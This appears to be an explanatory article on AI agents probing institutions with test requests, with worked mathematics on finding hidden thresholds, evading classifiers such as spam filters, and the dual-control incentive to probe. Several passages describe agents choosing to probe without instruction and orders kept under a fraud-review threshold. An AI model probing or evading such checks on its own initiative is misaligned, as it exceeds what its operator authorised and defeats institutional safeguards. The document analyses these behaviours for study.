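# Exploratory probing by AI agents: test requests sent to learn how institutions respond

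## What does it mean for an AI agent to probe an institution?

Exploratory probing is the practice of sending an institution requests to learn from its replies how it decides. People have always done this to some extent. For example, a shopkeeper can find out how much credit a wholesaler will extend by asking for a little more each month until the answer changes. An AI agent can do the same with less effort because it can send many requests, vary them in small steps and keep every reply. The subject draws on computer security, the theory of learning from queries and AI safety research, and incidents on government websites in 2026 have made it a practical concern too.

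### Agents, institutions and decision rules

An agent here is an AI system that takes actions over many steps and sees the results. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on exploration by language-model agents, gives the standard formal definition. At each step the agent receives an observation, and its policy (the procedure that picks actions) chooses the next action based on the goal and the whole history of the interaction. For probing, the history is the important part because it lets the agent base each new request on how the institution responded to earlier ones.

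An institution is any organisation that receives requests and decides on them, such as a bank, a supplier, a public office or an online platform. Its reply includes more than the wording of what it sends back. If a confirmation that usually takes a minute takes two days, the delay is part of the reply.

A decision rule determines how an institution replies to a request, and it may be a written policy, software or an official's habit. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents discover hidden rules, uses nearly the same definition: a mapping from an agent's action to its outcome. Some of the benchmark's rules add up evidence from several factors. Others require every condition to hold, require any one of them, or check the factors in order of priority. The simplest kind of rule compares one number with a threshold, the value at which the reply changes.

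Businesses commonly use rules with thresholds. *Ecommerce fraud prevention*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, mentions that sellers can require manual review of orders above a certain value. Public agencies also use thresholds, and do not always publish them. *Medicare NCCI Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs)*, a page from CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, describes limits on how many units of a service a provider would normally claim for one patient on one day. CMS publishes most of these limits, updating them quarterly, but keeps others confidential. Claims over the limit are denied automatically, and the provider may appeal, according to *Top Provider Questions*, a help page from the Medicare contractor CGS Medicare.

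Some rules are not written down. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* warn developers that the company will reject apps that go "over the line", and define the line with a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it". The rule that decides which apps pass therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers may apply it differently. Anyone who wants to know where the line is has little to go on except past decisions.

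### What makes a request a test

A test request, or probe, is a request the sender chose at least partly to learn about the institution's decision rule from the reply. Ordinary variation is the differences between requests that come from the task itself and would exist even if the sender learned nothing from the replies.

An AI agent can probe an institution through an order, a filing or a design. Suppose an agent buys paper for a school that uses 40 boxes a month. It might order 60 boxes one month and 90 the next to see how large an order can get before the wholesaler stops delivering on the same day. An agent that prepares travel claims for a charity might send a grants office one claim with a single line of justification and the next with a full page, to find out how much detail the office requires. An agent that draws house extensions might submit two versions of a plan to a town's planning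 office, identical except for roof height, to see which passes without a query.

In each example the request also serves a practical purpose. The school gets its paper, and the charity may get its money. That is why the definition says "at least partly". Real institutions differ from the laboratory in this respect. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the agent has one tool for trying out cases of its own design and another for submitting the decisions that count. A supplier receives test orders through the same form as all other orders, and will pack, ship and bill them too.

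Probing is not improper in itself. Apple threatens to expel developers who try to trick its review process, but a developer who submits an honest app, reads the rejection and submits a changed version is using the process as intended. Whether a particular probe is objectionable depends on what it misrepresents, how much it burdens the institution and what the sender does with the answer.

### A supplier with a hidden threshold

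The whole argument can be illustrated with one hypothetical example. A bolt supplier confirms small orders automatically but sends orders above a certain size to a clerk for manual review before shipping. The supplier does not disclose this threshold, and a furniture maker's purchasing agent knows only that it lies between 0 and 10,000 units.

Write θ for the threshold and q for the size of an order. The decision rule is then:

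- if q ≤ θ, the supplier confirms the order at once;
- if q > θ, a clerk reviews it first, which takes three days.

Suppose the supplier immediately confirms an order of 3,000 but holds an order of 8,000 for review. The agent can conclude that θ is at least 3,000 and below 8,000. Orders of 900 or 9,000 would teach it nothing more, because it can already predict the replies. Only an order between 3,000 and 8,000 can narrow the range.

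This reasoning assumes that the rule depends only on order size and doesn't change over time, that the supplier judges each order independently of earlier ones, and that the agent can tell the two replies apart. Real institutions often break these assumptions. For example, if θ changed last week, the agent's range for it may be wrong.

An agent that knows the threshold θ can keep its orders just below it and avoid the delay. Whether that harms anyone depends on why the supplier reviews large orders. Little is lost if the review only checks that there is enough stock, but if it is meant to catch fraud or customers who cannot pay, a customer can escape it by keeping orders under the threshold.

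To learn from probes across separate tasks, an agent needs persistent memory, meaning records that it keeps from one task to the next, including past replies. In the supplier's case, the agent would need to record only the largest order confirmed at once and the smallest one held for review. Research systems keep much more. The agent in *Memento 3* (2026) maintains a "rulebook" of its current hypotheses about how its environment works, and revises the rulebook while the underlying language model stays fixed. So an agent can learn an institution's rule without retraining, and its operator (the person or company that runs it) can in principle open and read the file where it stores what it has learned.

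How an agent records its experience affects what it can learn later. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared several ways for agents to store experience in unfamiliar games. With the model Kimi K3, a memory that kept full histories did better overall than methods that first distilled the histories into rules. In one game, an agent using a distilling method tried a single combination of gems, failed, and then wrote itself an instruction not to test any other untried combination. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by noting "large orders are slow" after one review at 8,000 and not recording the amount. If an agent keeps full histories, it can go back months later and infer a threshold from replies that nobody collected for that purpose.

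### Four cases

Varied orders at the supplier's door can have four different origins, and much of the disagreement about probing comes from running them together.

The simplest kind is ordered probing, in which an operator tells the agent to probe. For example, a furniture maker tells its agent to find the order size at which manual review starts, and the agent sends orders of different sizes until it finds that threshold. The orders are test requests, the instruction is on record, and the operator who gave it is responsible.

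Safety researchers worry about chosen probing, in which the agent itself decides to run tests. For example, an operator asks only for a steady supply of bolts with as few delays as possible, and the agent decides to place test orders to achieve this. It needs 4,800 bolts, orders 5,500, and notes what happens. The operator may never learn of the test. Agents may not do this by default, however. *Look Before You Leap* describes a standard set-up in which every action serves the current task and designers have to add exploration as a separate process. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible, so the agents often explore too little. These findings concern agents with a task to finish, and an agent that will order from the same supplier for years has more to gain from probing.

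An agent can also learn incidentally, through normal work. The factory's needs differ from month to month, so the agent orders 2,100 bolts, then 4,800, then 7,300, each time exactly what the factory requires. The third order goes to review. The agent now has the same range for θ that deliberate tests at those sizes would have given, although it sent no test requests. It can learn even from a refusal that gives no reason. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) uses a simulated household in which an agent isn't told, for instance, that it cannot hold two objects at once. When it tries, the only feedback is "Nothing happened". The paper's method adds a second component that infers the unstated rule from the agent's actions and the feedback.

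Finally, an agent can vary its requests without learning anything about how an institution responds. It might order 400 bolts, then 700, then 650, when it already knows that an order for 3,000 goes through. The supplier might send everyone the same acknowledgement and review large orders without any visible delay. Or the agent might have no persistent memory, so it loses each reply by the next task. An observer who saw only the changing order sizes might wrongly suspect probing in all three cases.

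An agent can move from incidental learning to deliberate probing within a single month. Suppose ordinary demand led it to place the order of 7,300 that was reviewed, and it then rounds its next order up from 4,800 to 5,500 to narrow the range. Only the second order is a probe, although both look like unremarkable purchases in the supplier's order book. The difference is whether the agent would have sent the same order if the reply taught it nothing, which a list of orders alone will seldom show.

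The supplier can be equally exposed whether the agent was told to probe, chose to probe, or learned incidentally, because all three can leave the same number in the agent's memory. The origin matters more for assigning blame and deciding what to change. An operator can withdraw an instruction to probe, but it can't stop the agent from learning incidentally when a factory needs different quantities of bolts.

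### Systems meant to know only a narrow field

Incidental learning complicates one proposal in AI safety, to build systems that are expert in a technical field but know little about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the case for it. By "human models" they mostly mean models of how people evaluate things, such as what people approve of or what looks good to them when they have limited time to judge.

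Kumar and Garrabrant's leading argument concerns audits. Suppose an advanced AI system designs a city's transit network and people check the design before anyone builds it. Their approval is fairly strong evidence of a good design if the system has no model of them, but weaker evidence if it does, because the system may have fitted the design to their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose high score is weaker evidence of mastering the subject. They also worry that a buggy system with an accurate model of human psychology can infer which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They do not present the case as decisive, and concede that a system without human models is hard to use well.

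The post is about models of people, and only part of it applies to institutions. Its argument about audits applies when the institution is the auditor, such as when a planning office checks a building for safety and the designer's system has learned what the office looks at. The post's other concern, that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, doesn't apply to a model of a supplier's order threshold.

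Suppose a developer accepts the argument and trains a design system on structural engineering alone, with nothing about planning offices. Filtering training data this way can work well at keeping knowledge out of a model during training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents on hazardous biology. The models lacked the removed knowledge and largely failed to regain it through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. But the researchers also wrote a 1,000-question test with an "open-book" version, which gave the model a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well on that version, so they could use information they had never learned in training once someone supplied it.

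*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had argued that this is to be expected. In its example, a developer has perfectly removed the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so it can reason about tigers when a user describes a big striped cat. Learning a review threshold requires even less, because the design system can record that plans with roofs above a certain height come back three weeks later than the rest without any concept of a clerk or a planning office. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes more generally that a model trained without some capability may still acquire it through online retrieval.

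A model can learn only a limited amount this way. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on text from before 1931 and then showed them examples of Python programs. The models wrote some correct programs, but only one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and they did far worse than models trained on web text. Their results improved slowly with model size. Filtering out later facts also proved hard, since the largest model had still learned some details of the Second World War.

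Both experiments put useful material directly into the model's input, either a passage containing the answer or a set of working programs. An institution's reply gives the agent much less information. The supplier's reply to one order shows only whether θ is above or below the size of that order, so the agent has to work out the rest from a series of replies.

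## How many test requests does it take to learn a hidden rule?

The number of test requests depends on the shape of the rule and how freely the agent can choose what to send. Finding a single threshold takes few requests if the agent can pick their sizes. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent wants to know the bolt supplier's limit θ, which lies between 0 and 10,000 units, to within 10 units. Ten well-chosen orders are enough, while orders of random sizes would take about 2,000.

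### Halving the range

The agent orders the quantity in the middle of the range that is still open. Either reply rules out half of that range, and the agent repeats the step on what remains. With θ at 6,200, the search runs like this:

| Order | Units | Reply | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | confirmed | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 7,500 | reviewed | 5,000 to 7,500 |
| 3 | 6,250 | reviewed | 5,000 to 6,250 |
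| 4 | 5,625 | confirmed | 5,625 to 6,250 |
| 5 | 5,938 | confirmed | 5,938 to 6,250 |
| 6 | 6,094 | confirmed | 6,094 to 6,250 |
| 7 | 6,172 | confirmed | 6,172 to 6,250 |
| 8 | 6,211 | reviewed | 6,172 to 6,211 |
| 9 | 6,192 | confirmed | 6,192 to 6,211 |
| 10 | 6,202 | reviewed | 6,192 to 6,202 |

After k orders the open range is about 10,000/2^k units wide, so narrowing it to 10 units takes ten orders (log₂ 1,000 is 9.97). Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the general formula, ⌈log₂(G/η)⌉ for a starting range G and a tolerance η, and note that no method has a better worst case. Nine orders can't guarantee an answer here because the agent has to tell apart 1,000 slots of ten units each, and nine yes-or-no replies can come in only 512 patterns, compared with 1,024 for ten. Doubling the starting range adds one order.

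Now suppose the agent does no testing, and the factory's needs produce n orders with sizes spread uniformly at random over a range of length L. The agent then knows that θ lies between the largest order that went straight through and the smallest that went to review. The n orders cut the range into n + 1 pieces with an average length of L/(n+1). The distance from θ to the nearest order in each direction is about that long on average, so the expected gap between the two orders is about 2L/(n+1). For a gap of 10 units in a range of 10,000, n has to be 1,999. At one order a week, that takes about 38 years, compared with ten weeks for halving.

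Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, state the contrast in general terms. To learn a threshold rule with an error of at most ε, as a share of all cases, a learner needs about 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. Real orders aren't spread evenly. A factory that never needs more than 3,000 bolts will never locate a limit of 6,200 from its ordinary orders, but it also has little need to know that limit.

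Background knowledge can shorten the search further. If the agent knows that suppliers set such limits at whole thousands, it has ten candidates left and needs three or four orders. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024) shows that the expected number of queries in this kind of search can't fall much below the entropy of the threshold's true distribution (a measure of how uncertain its position is), and that a misleading prediction adds queries, the number of which grows with the logarithm of the prediction's error. If the limit weren't a whole thousand, our agent might settle on 6,000, find that 6,100 also goes through, and have to keep searching.

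Halving works because every reply shows whether θ is higher or lower than the size tested, but under some rules the replies don't show this. A supplier might review only orders between 6,200 and 6,210 units because a fraudster once used that size. An immediate confirmation at 5,000 then doesn't reveal whether the band lies above or below. The agent can do little better than test sizes about 10 units apart, which could take up to about 1,000 requests. Wang and Dughmi show that for rules that single out an interval, letting the agent choose its requests doesn't exponentially reduce the number it needs.

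### When some replies are wrong

Suppose one reply in ten is misleading, for example because a clerk approves a large order that should have been held, or a small order is delayed while the system is down. A search that halves the range with each request can't recover from a wrong reply, because it continues in the wrong half. In a search of ten requests, the probability that every reply is right is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the search fails about two times in three.

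Information theory sets a floor on how many orders any method needs. Picking out one slot among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. A reliable reply supplies at most one bit. A reply that is wrong with probability p supplies less, and Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give the amount as

I(p) = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

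The term h(p) is the agent's remaining uncertainty about whether the reply was true. For p = 0.1, it is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469, which leaves 0.531 bits per reply. Dividing 9.97 by 0.531 gives 18.8, so the agent needs about 19 orders instead of ten.

That figure is a bound, and a dependable search takes more orders. Gu and Xu report a method from the 1970s whose average number of queries is at most (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1−p)/p))/I(p), where n is the number of slots and δ the accepted chance of a wrong result. For 1,000 slots and 95% certainty, that is about 33 orders. The agent could instead repeat each order and go with the majority. To be 95% sure of ten correct majorities in a row, it would need the best of seven at every step, or up to 70 orders.

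The better methods never discard half the slots. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, describe one in which the searcher gives every slot a probability and asks at the point that splits the total probability in half. If one reply in ten is wrong, the searcher then multiplies the probabilities on the side the reply favours by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2. A wrong reply lowers the probability of the correct slot, but later replies can raise it again.

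Gretta and Price also consider a more realistic kind of noise, in which replies are least reliable near the cutoff, where the agent most wants them. Two clerks may disagree about an order of 6,150 bolts but never about one of 600. The agent then has to settle for finding an order size at which the chance of review is close to some chosen level. All these calculations assume that errors are independent. If the supplier's software misfiles every order of exactly 5,000 units, repeating that order will produce the same error each time.

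### Rules with several features

Most institutions look at more than one number. Lowd and Meek (2005) model such cases in *Adversarial Learning*, using spam filters as their example. A request is a list of n features, and the rule either flags it or lets it pass. The searcher can send membership queries, which are requests of its choosing, and learn whether the rule flags each one. It starts out knowing one request that the rule flags and one that passes.

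The searcher also has a cost function, because some passing requests are worth more to it than others. Write x^a for the request it would ideally send. A request x then costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ^a|,

where aᵢ is the price of moving feature i by one unit. The aim is to find a passing request whose cost is at or near the minimum. Lowd and Meek call a family of rules learnable in this sense if the number of queries grows only polynomially with n, like n or n², and not exponentially, like 2^n.

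The easiest rule to learn that involves several features is a conjunction, which flags a request only if every condition on a list holds. Suppose a grants office sends back a travel claim if the trip was abroad, the claim is late and a receipt is missing. The form has 20 yes-or-no features, and a charity's agent doesn't know which three matter. It starts with a claim that the office sent back and flips one feature at a time. If the claim now passes, that feature is on the list, because breaking any one condition lifts the flag. Twenty queries reveal the whole rule, although the features allow 1,048,576 combinations. So few are enough largely because the agent starts with a claim that meets every condition.

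Yes-or-no rules in general are harder. Lowd and Meek describe a rule that accepts exactly two combinations of features. A searcher that knows one but would prefer the other can find it only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many combinations.

Many automated systems use linear rules, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the request if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous quantities, such as amounts or dates, Lowd and Meek prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough. The searcher changes a flagged request into a passing one feature by feature until the reply flips. A binary search on the feature that flipped it brings the request close to the boundary. The searcher then measures how far each other feature has to move to change the reply, which reveals that feature's weight relative to the first. Each measurement is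 a search along one line that takes a logarithmic number of queries, and there is roughly one search per feature. To pass while giving up as little as possible, the searcher then changes only the feature that moves the score most for a given sacrifice.

When features are yes-or-no, the searcher can't adjust them gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Suppose four features have weights 3, 7, 12 and 20, a fifth has weight 0.5, and a rule flags totals above 22. The fifth feature matters only if some of the other four add up to exactly 22, as 3, 7 and 12 do. If the threshold were 21, no combination would add up to it, so the fifth feature would never matter. Finding out whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is hard with hundreds of features even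 for someone who can read all the weights.

This gives an institution only limited protection. Lowd and Meek show that if every feature change counts equally, a searcher can use polynomially many queries to find a passing request that changes at most twice the minimum number of features, without learning which of the remaining features matter.

Lowd and Meek tested their search algorithm on two spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. More than half the time, the search ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. But the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the searcher could use. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because no permitted change flipped the filter's reply. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm for ease of proof and expected that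 domain knowledge would greatly reduce the number of queries. Even so, a "polynomial" number of queries can be far more than a supplier gets from one customer in a lifetime, though that many might go unnoticed on a mail server.

An agent may also need many queries to find its first flagged example. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied linear rules in which one of the two replies is rare. If that reply occurs in a share p of cases, the learner generally needs about 1/p queries before it sees one. An office that flags one claim in 500 will therefore pass several hundred before the agent sees a flagged one, unless the operator's old files already contain an example. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a few such examples from existing records remove the need for this initial search.

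They also compare learners that invent their queries with learners that can only pick from a pool of existing cases. For these rules, picking from a pool has almost no advantage over random examples unless the pool is exponentially large. An agent that sends only requests its operator really needs has only a pool to pick from. It can still find a single threshold quickly if the factory has orders of many sizes waiting and the agent may decide which goes first. It loses most of that speed when the rule combines several features.

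### Finding a good request without learning the rule

A purchasing agent rarely needs to know the supplier's whole rule. It just needs an order that goes through promptly and is close to what the factory wants. Nelson and colleagues show that finding such an order can take far fewer test requests than learning the whole rule. They consider rules for which either the flagged or the passing requests form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. These include linear rules and many systems that flag requests too far from normal. The number of test requests needed to map the boundary of a general convex set grows exponentially with the number of features. The number needed to find a passing request nearly as close as possible to the desired one grows only polynomially, provided that distance is the sum of the changes to each feature.

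Suppose the flagged set is convex. The requests that cost no more than some amount C form a diamond around the ideal request, with two corners for each of the D features, and each corner changes only that feature. If the rule flags every corner, convexity means that it also flags everything inside, so every passing request must cost at least C. If any corner passes, the searcher has a request that costs C. Each round of corner queries therefore lets the searcher halve the range of possible minimum costs, just as it halved the range for θ. With 20 features, starting bounds that differ by a factor of 1,000 and a target within 10% of the minimum, seven rounds of at most 40 queries are enough, for a total of at most 280.

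The result depends heavily on how the sender measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners that the sender could test in place of the whole shape. Nelson and colleagues prove that every method then needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. For the same 20 features and 10% target, their lower bound is about seven million queries.

### Learning a rule back from its ordinary decisions

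The searches described so far depend on choosing which requests to send. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that an outsider often doesn't need to choose. By their Theorem 2.1, if an institution can efficiently learn its rule from data, an outsider can efficiently learn that rule from the institution's decisions, to any accuracy short of perfection.

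The proof assumes that the institution picked its rule from some family, such as all linear scoring rules, using a learning algorithm that works for any mix of cases. The outsider collects cases with the institution's decisions on them and runs the same algorithm. The institution's rule belongs to the family and fits these decisions exactly, so the algorithm can get as close to it as the outsider likes. The outsider's job is easier in one respect, because the institution had to learn from real fraud or spam, which perhaps no rule in the family fits without error.

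This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's hardness result because the two measure success differently. Vorobeychik and Li count errors as a share of the cases that turn up. A feature that matters only in one rare combination hardly affects that share, so the outsider can get it wrong and still predict nearly every decision. Since the algorithm works for any mix of cases, an agent that sees only its own operator's orders can still learn how the rule treats orders like those, though it learns little about unusual ones.

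Under the theorem, a polynomial number of examples is enough, but that number may still be large. Learning the supplier's threshold from ordinary cases, for example, takes the 2,000 random orders rather than the ten chosen ones. The theorem also assumes that the outsider sees the same features as the institution and knows the right family of rules. Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on email from the Enron company with two common types of spam filter. Their copies largely behaved as the theory predicts, and did so more closely for the more accurate type of filter. Copying became less accurate when the institution switched at random between different rules, though this defence has its own drawbacks.

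### What the models assume

Most of these models count requests but ignore their cost, whereas the furniture maker has to pay for every test order and wait three days for each one above θ. Halving may be a poor plan for the furniture maker, because most of its test orders go to review if θ is low. Kleinberg and Leighton showed this in 2003 for a seller looking for the highest price a buyer will pay. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) takes that pricing problem further.

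*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a more cautious search for the same problem. The searcher starts low and goes up in equal steps until one fails, then returns to the last success and goes up again in much smaller steps. For the bolt supplier, steps of 5,000, 2,500, 625, 39 and finally 10 units would trigger at most five reviews, against as many as ten with halving, but the agent might have to place two dozen orders. *Binary Search with Distance-Dependent Costs* (2023) covers the related case in which a guess is worse the further it is from the correct value, as with a wrong dose of medicine.

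The models also assume that each answer arrives before the next request goes out. If a planning office takes eight weeks to review each plan, ten plans in sequence take 80 weeks. Submitting several at once saves time. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) cites a result by Snir that with p simultaneous queries, locating a value among n dividing points takes exactly ⌈log(n+1)/log(p+1)⌉ rounds. Submitting nine plans at a time would therefore distinguish 1,000 possible height limits in three rounds, or 24 weeks. But one applicant would have to submit 27 plans instead of ten, and the office would have nine of them under review at once.

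Those plans would also have to be real. Nelson and colleagues point out that a searcher can't send an arbitrary combination of features. It has to send an actual email, or in our case an actual plan for a house extension, and it may not know which features the institution looks at. The charity's agent faces the same limit, because it can't change "trip abroad" to "trip at home" on a true claim.

The rule may also change during the search. *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise* (2016) shows that if the target drifts at a constant but unknown speed, the search becomes about half as fast, since the searcher must learn the speed as well as the position. Institutions tend to change their rules in jumps, which is worse because the agent may keep searching a range that no longer contains θ. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a searcher learns about a frequently retrained filter would be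 any use the next day.

Finally, the basic models assume that the institution answers each request as if it had never heard from the sender before. Research on repeated pricing, where the seller searches and the buyer answers yes or no, shows how much this assumption matters. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, observe that a buyer who knows the seller is halving the search range each time can keep the price below half of what the goods are worth to it by falsely refusing once. Similarly, a supplier that recognised the pattern could send the first order of 5,000 to review even though it would normally approve it, and the agent would then look for θ only below 5,000.

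A searcher can protect itself against a limited number of false replies. In the method of Kalupahana and colleagues, it rechecks both ends of its range before each halving and steps back when a reply contradicts them. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of false replies, plus a logarithmic term. A patient opponent is harder to overcome. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that if the buyer cares as much about future rounds as about the present one, the seller can gain nothing from what it has learned. But deceiving the searcher has drawbacks. A supplier that holds back orders it would normally confirm uses up clerks' time and makes deliveries late, and it would have to do the same to honest customers if it couldn't tell them from the one testing it.

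## Why would an agent send test requests when nobody asked it to?

An agent may send test requests, even if its instructions don't mention testing, because what it learns from a reply can gain it more on later orders than it loses on the test. For example, if an operator asks only for the highest income over a year of dealing with one supplier, the best plan may begin with an order that looks like a mistake when judged on its own.

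### Acting and learning at once

Engineers call this problem dual control, after a theory that the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum published in 1960. A controller is anything that sets the inputs of a system, such as the software that regulates a furnace. When a controller doesn't know exactly how the system responds, its inputs can both change the system and produce information about it. These two effects often conflict. Alpcan and Shames point out in *An Information-Based Learning Approach to Dual Control* that experiments disturb the system the controller has to manage, and that the most informative input may not be the best one for the task.

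Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, derived an approximate formula that splits the expected cost of an action into three terms:

- The deterministic term is the cost if the controller's current estimates were exactly right and nothing random happened.
- The caution term is the extra cost from uncertainty that the action can't reduce but can make more or less harmful. A strong input whose effect is poorly known can miss its target by a long way.
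- The probing term is the extra cost that arises because the controller will still be uncertain when it makes its later decisions. An action that reveals more now makes this term smaller.

The controller picks the action with the lowest total cost over several steps. Probing follows from this without a separate goal, provided the controller plans on seeing future results and acting on them. A controller that uses only past observations can still learn, but it never chooses an action in order to learn.

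Bar-Shalom and Tse tested this on a system whose state is a single number, which the controller tries to keep near zero for two periods. The state drifts upwards if left alone. The controller can push it back but doesn't know how strongly its pushes act. In their Case I, the deterministic term is lowest at a first push of 2.53. The caution term rises with the size of the push and the probing term falls, and the sum of all three is lowest at 1.33. A search using 10,000 simulated runs per candidate put the true optimum at 1.63. Uncertainty therefore made the best first push weaker, even after counting the value of learning.

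Case IV had the opposite result. The controller's best guess is that pushing has no effect, although the true effect could be fairly strong in either direction. A controller that relies on this guess doesn't push, so it learns nothing about the effect of pushing and doesn't push in the second period either. The state drifts to about 3.5 and then about 6, and the average cost is 24.10. Four of the five practical methods compared did this. The best first push was 1.67, which lowered the cost to 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method chose 2.40, and its cost was 18.70. The first push does no good by the controller's own estimate, and it lowers the cost only because the result shows how to push in the second period.

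Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that caution outweighs probing in the other six cases. Their figures support this clearly in five, where the best first push is about half to two-thirds of what a controller that ignored its uncertainty would choose. In the sixth, it is larger than that controller's choice (0.85 against 0.34), but the objective in that case ignores the state after the first period, so a large first push carries little penalty. All the cases last only two periods, so only one later decision can benefit from what the controller learns. Bar-Shalom and Tse say longer problems are needed to see how caution and probing interact.

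A cautious agent can also learn too little to become less cautious. *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course (Ritschel, 2025), describes a "turn-off phenomenon" in which an uncertain controller acts weakly, learns little as a result and becomes even more uncertain. Similarly, a purchasing agent could respond to a refusal by ordering so little that it never finds out that the supplier has raised its limit.

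How uncertain a controller must be before a test is worthwhile is clearest in a two-step problem from Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*. Leaving out constants, the controller's first input u should minimise

u² + 2mu + P/(1 + Pu²),

where m is its estimate of an unknown quantity and P is the variance of that estimate. The first two parts are the immediate cost, which is lowest at u = −m. The last part is the variance that remains at the second step. Suppose m is 0, so that doing nothing is best for now. If P is 4, doing nothing leaves a cost of 4, while an input of 0.87 costs 0.75 immediately and cuts the variance to 1, for a total of 1.75. If P is 1 or less, the controller is already sure enough that doing nothing is best. At the second and last step it has no reason to experiment, however uncertain it is.

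### A limit of 100 or 200 units

The same trade-off appears in a simple purchasing problem. Suppose a lamp wholesaler refuses any order above a fixed limit. A shop's agent knows that the limit is either 100 or 200 lamps, with equal probability. Each lamp earns the shop 1, and a refused order earns nothing and wastes time worth 20.

If the agent will place only one order, asking for 100 earns 100 for certain. Asking for 200 earns ½ × 200 − ½ × 20 = 90 on average, so the agent should ask for 100.

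Now suppose the agent will place n orders and remembers the replies. It can ask for 200 first, then keep ordering 200 if the wholesaler accepts or switch to 100 if not. With a limit of 200, it earns 200n. With a limit of 100, it loses 20 on the first order and earns 100 on each of the others, or 100n − 120. The average of the two is 150n − 60, compared with 100n for always ordering 100.

| Orders | Always ask for 100 | Try 200 first | Gain from testing |
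|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 2 | 200 | 240 | 40 |
| 5 | 500 | 690 | 190 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,440 | 440 |

The test reduces earnings on the first order by 10 and raises average earnings on each later order by 50. Over n orders, the value of information is therefore 50(n − 1), which exceeds the 10 given up whenever there is more than one order. Traders sometimes accept losing orders for the same reason.

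The agent should also test as early as possible, because it loses another 50 on average for each order it waits. A test on the last order loses 10 and gains nothing. An agent that reasons this way would send most of its probes at the start of a relationship, or soon after it suspects that a rule has changed.

### What removes the incentive, and what strengthens it

An agent that can't remember past replies faces every order as if it were the first. Asking for 200 earns 90 on average and asking for 100 earns 100, so the agent should ask for 100 however many orders follow. Limiting memory is therefore one possible safeguard. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of stored information by the losses it avoids in future tasks, and notes that reuse spreads the cost of acquiring it. The lamp test, for example, costs 10 on average whether the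 shop uses the answer once or a hundred times.

A short time horizon has the same effect as a lack of memory, because an agent whose goal covers only the current order has no later use for the replies it remembers. Suppose instead that the agent places two orders and gives the second a weight w relative to the first. Testing then earns 90 + 150w and playing safe earns 100 + 100w. Testing is better if w is above 0.2, so even an agent that heavily discounts the future may have reason to probe.

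*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, an experiment psychologists use to isolate this effect. Participants see some results from two slot machines and then make either one free choice or six. Researchers focus on the first free choice, because participants have the same amount of information in both conditions but can use what they learn from it only if more choices follow. A developer could compare an agent's first orders in the same way, telling it in some runs that it will deal with the supplier again and in others that it won't.

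The agent has less reason to test when refusals cost more. If a refusal costs c instead of 20, testing pays only when n is greater than 1 + c/100, so with a cost of 1,000 the agent needs at least 12 orders. If the wholesaler closes the account after a refusal, testing never pays, because the agent earns 200n or loses 20 with equal probability. That averages 100n − 10, which is 10 less than playing safe. The agent also has less reason to test if it thinks a limit of 200 is unlikely. If it puts the chance at only 5%, and a refusal again costs 20, it needs at least 23 orders to justify the test.

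Shared memory strengthens the incentive to test. Without it, ten agents that each place one order for a different branch of the shop would all ask for 100 and earn 1,000 in total. If they share a record of replies and order one after another, the first can ask for 200 and the others can use the answer, which raises the average total to 1,440. But the first agent's order then earns 90 instead of 100, so it has a reason to test only if its goal includes the other branches' earnings. Sharing also reduces the number of tests. Ten agents with ten orders each would all test the wholesaler if their memories were separate, but would need only one test between them if they shared a record.

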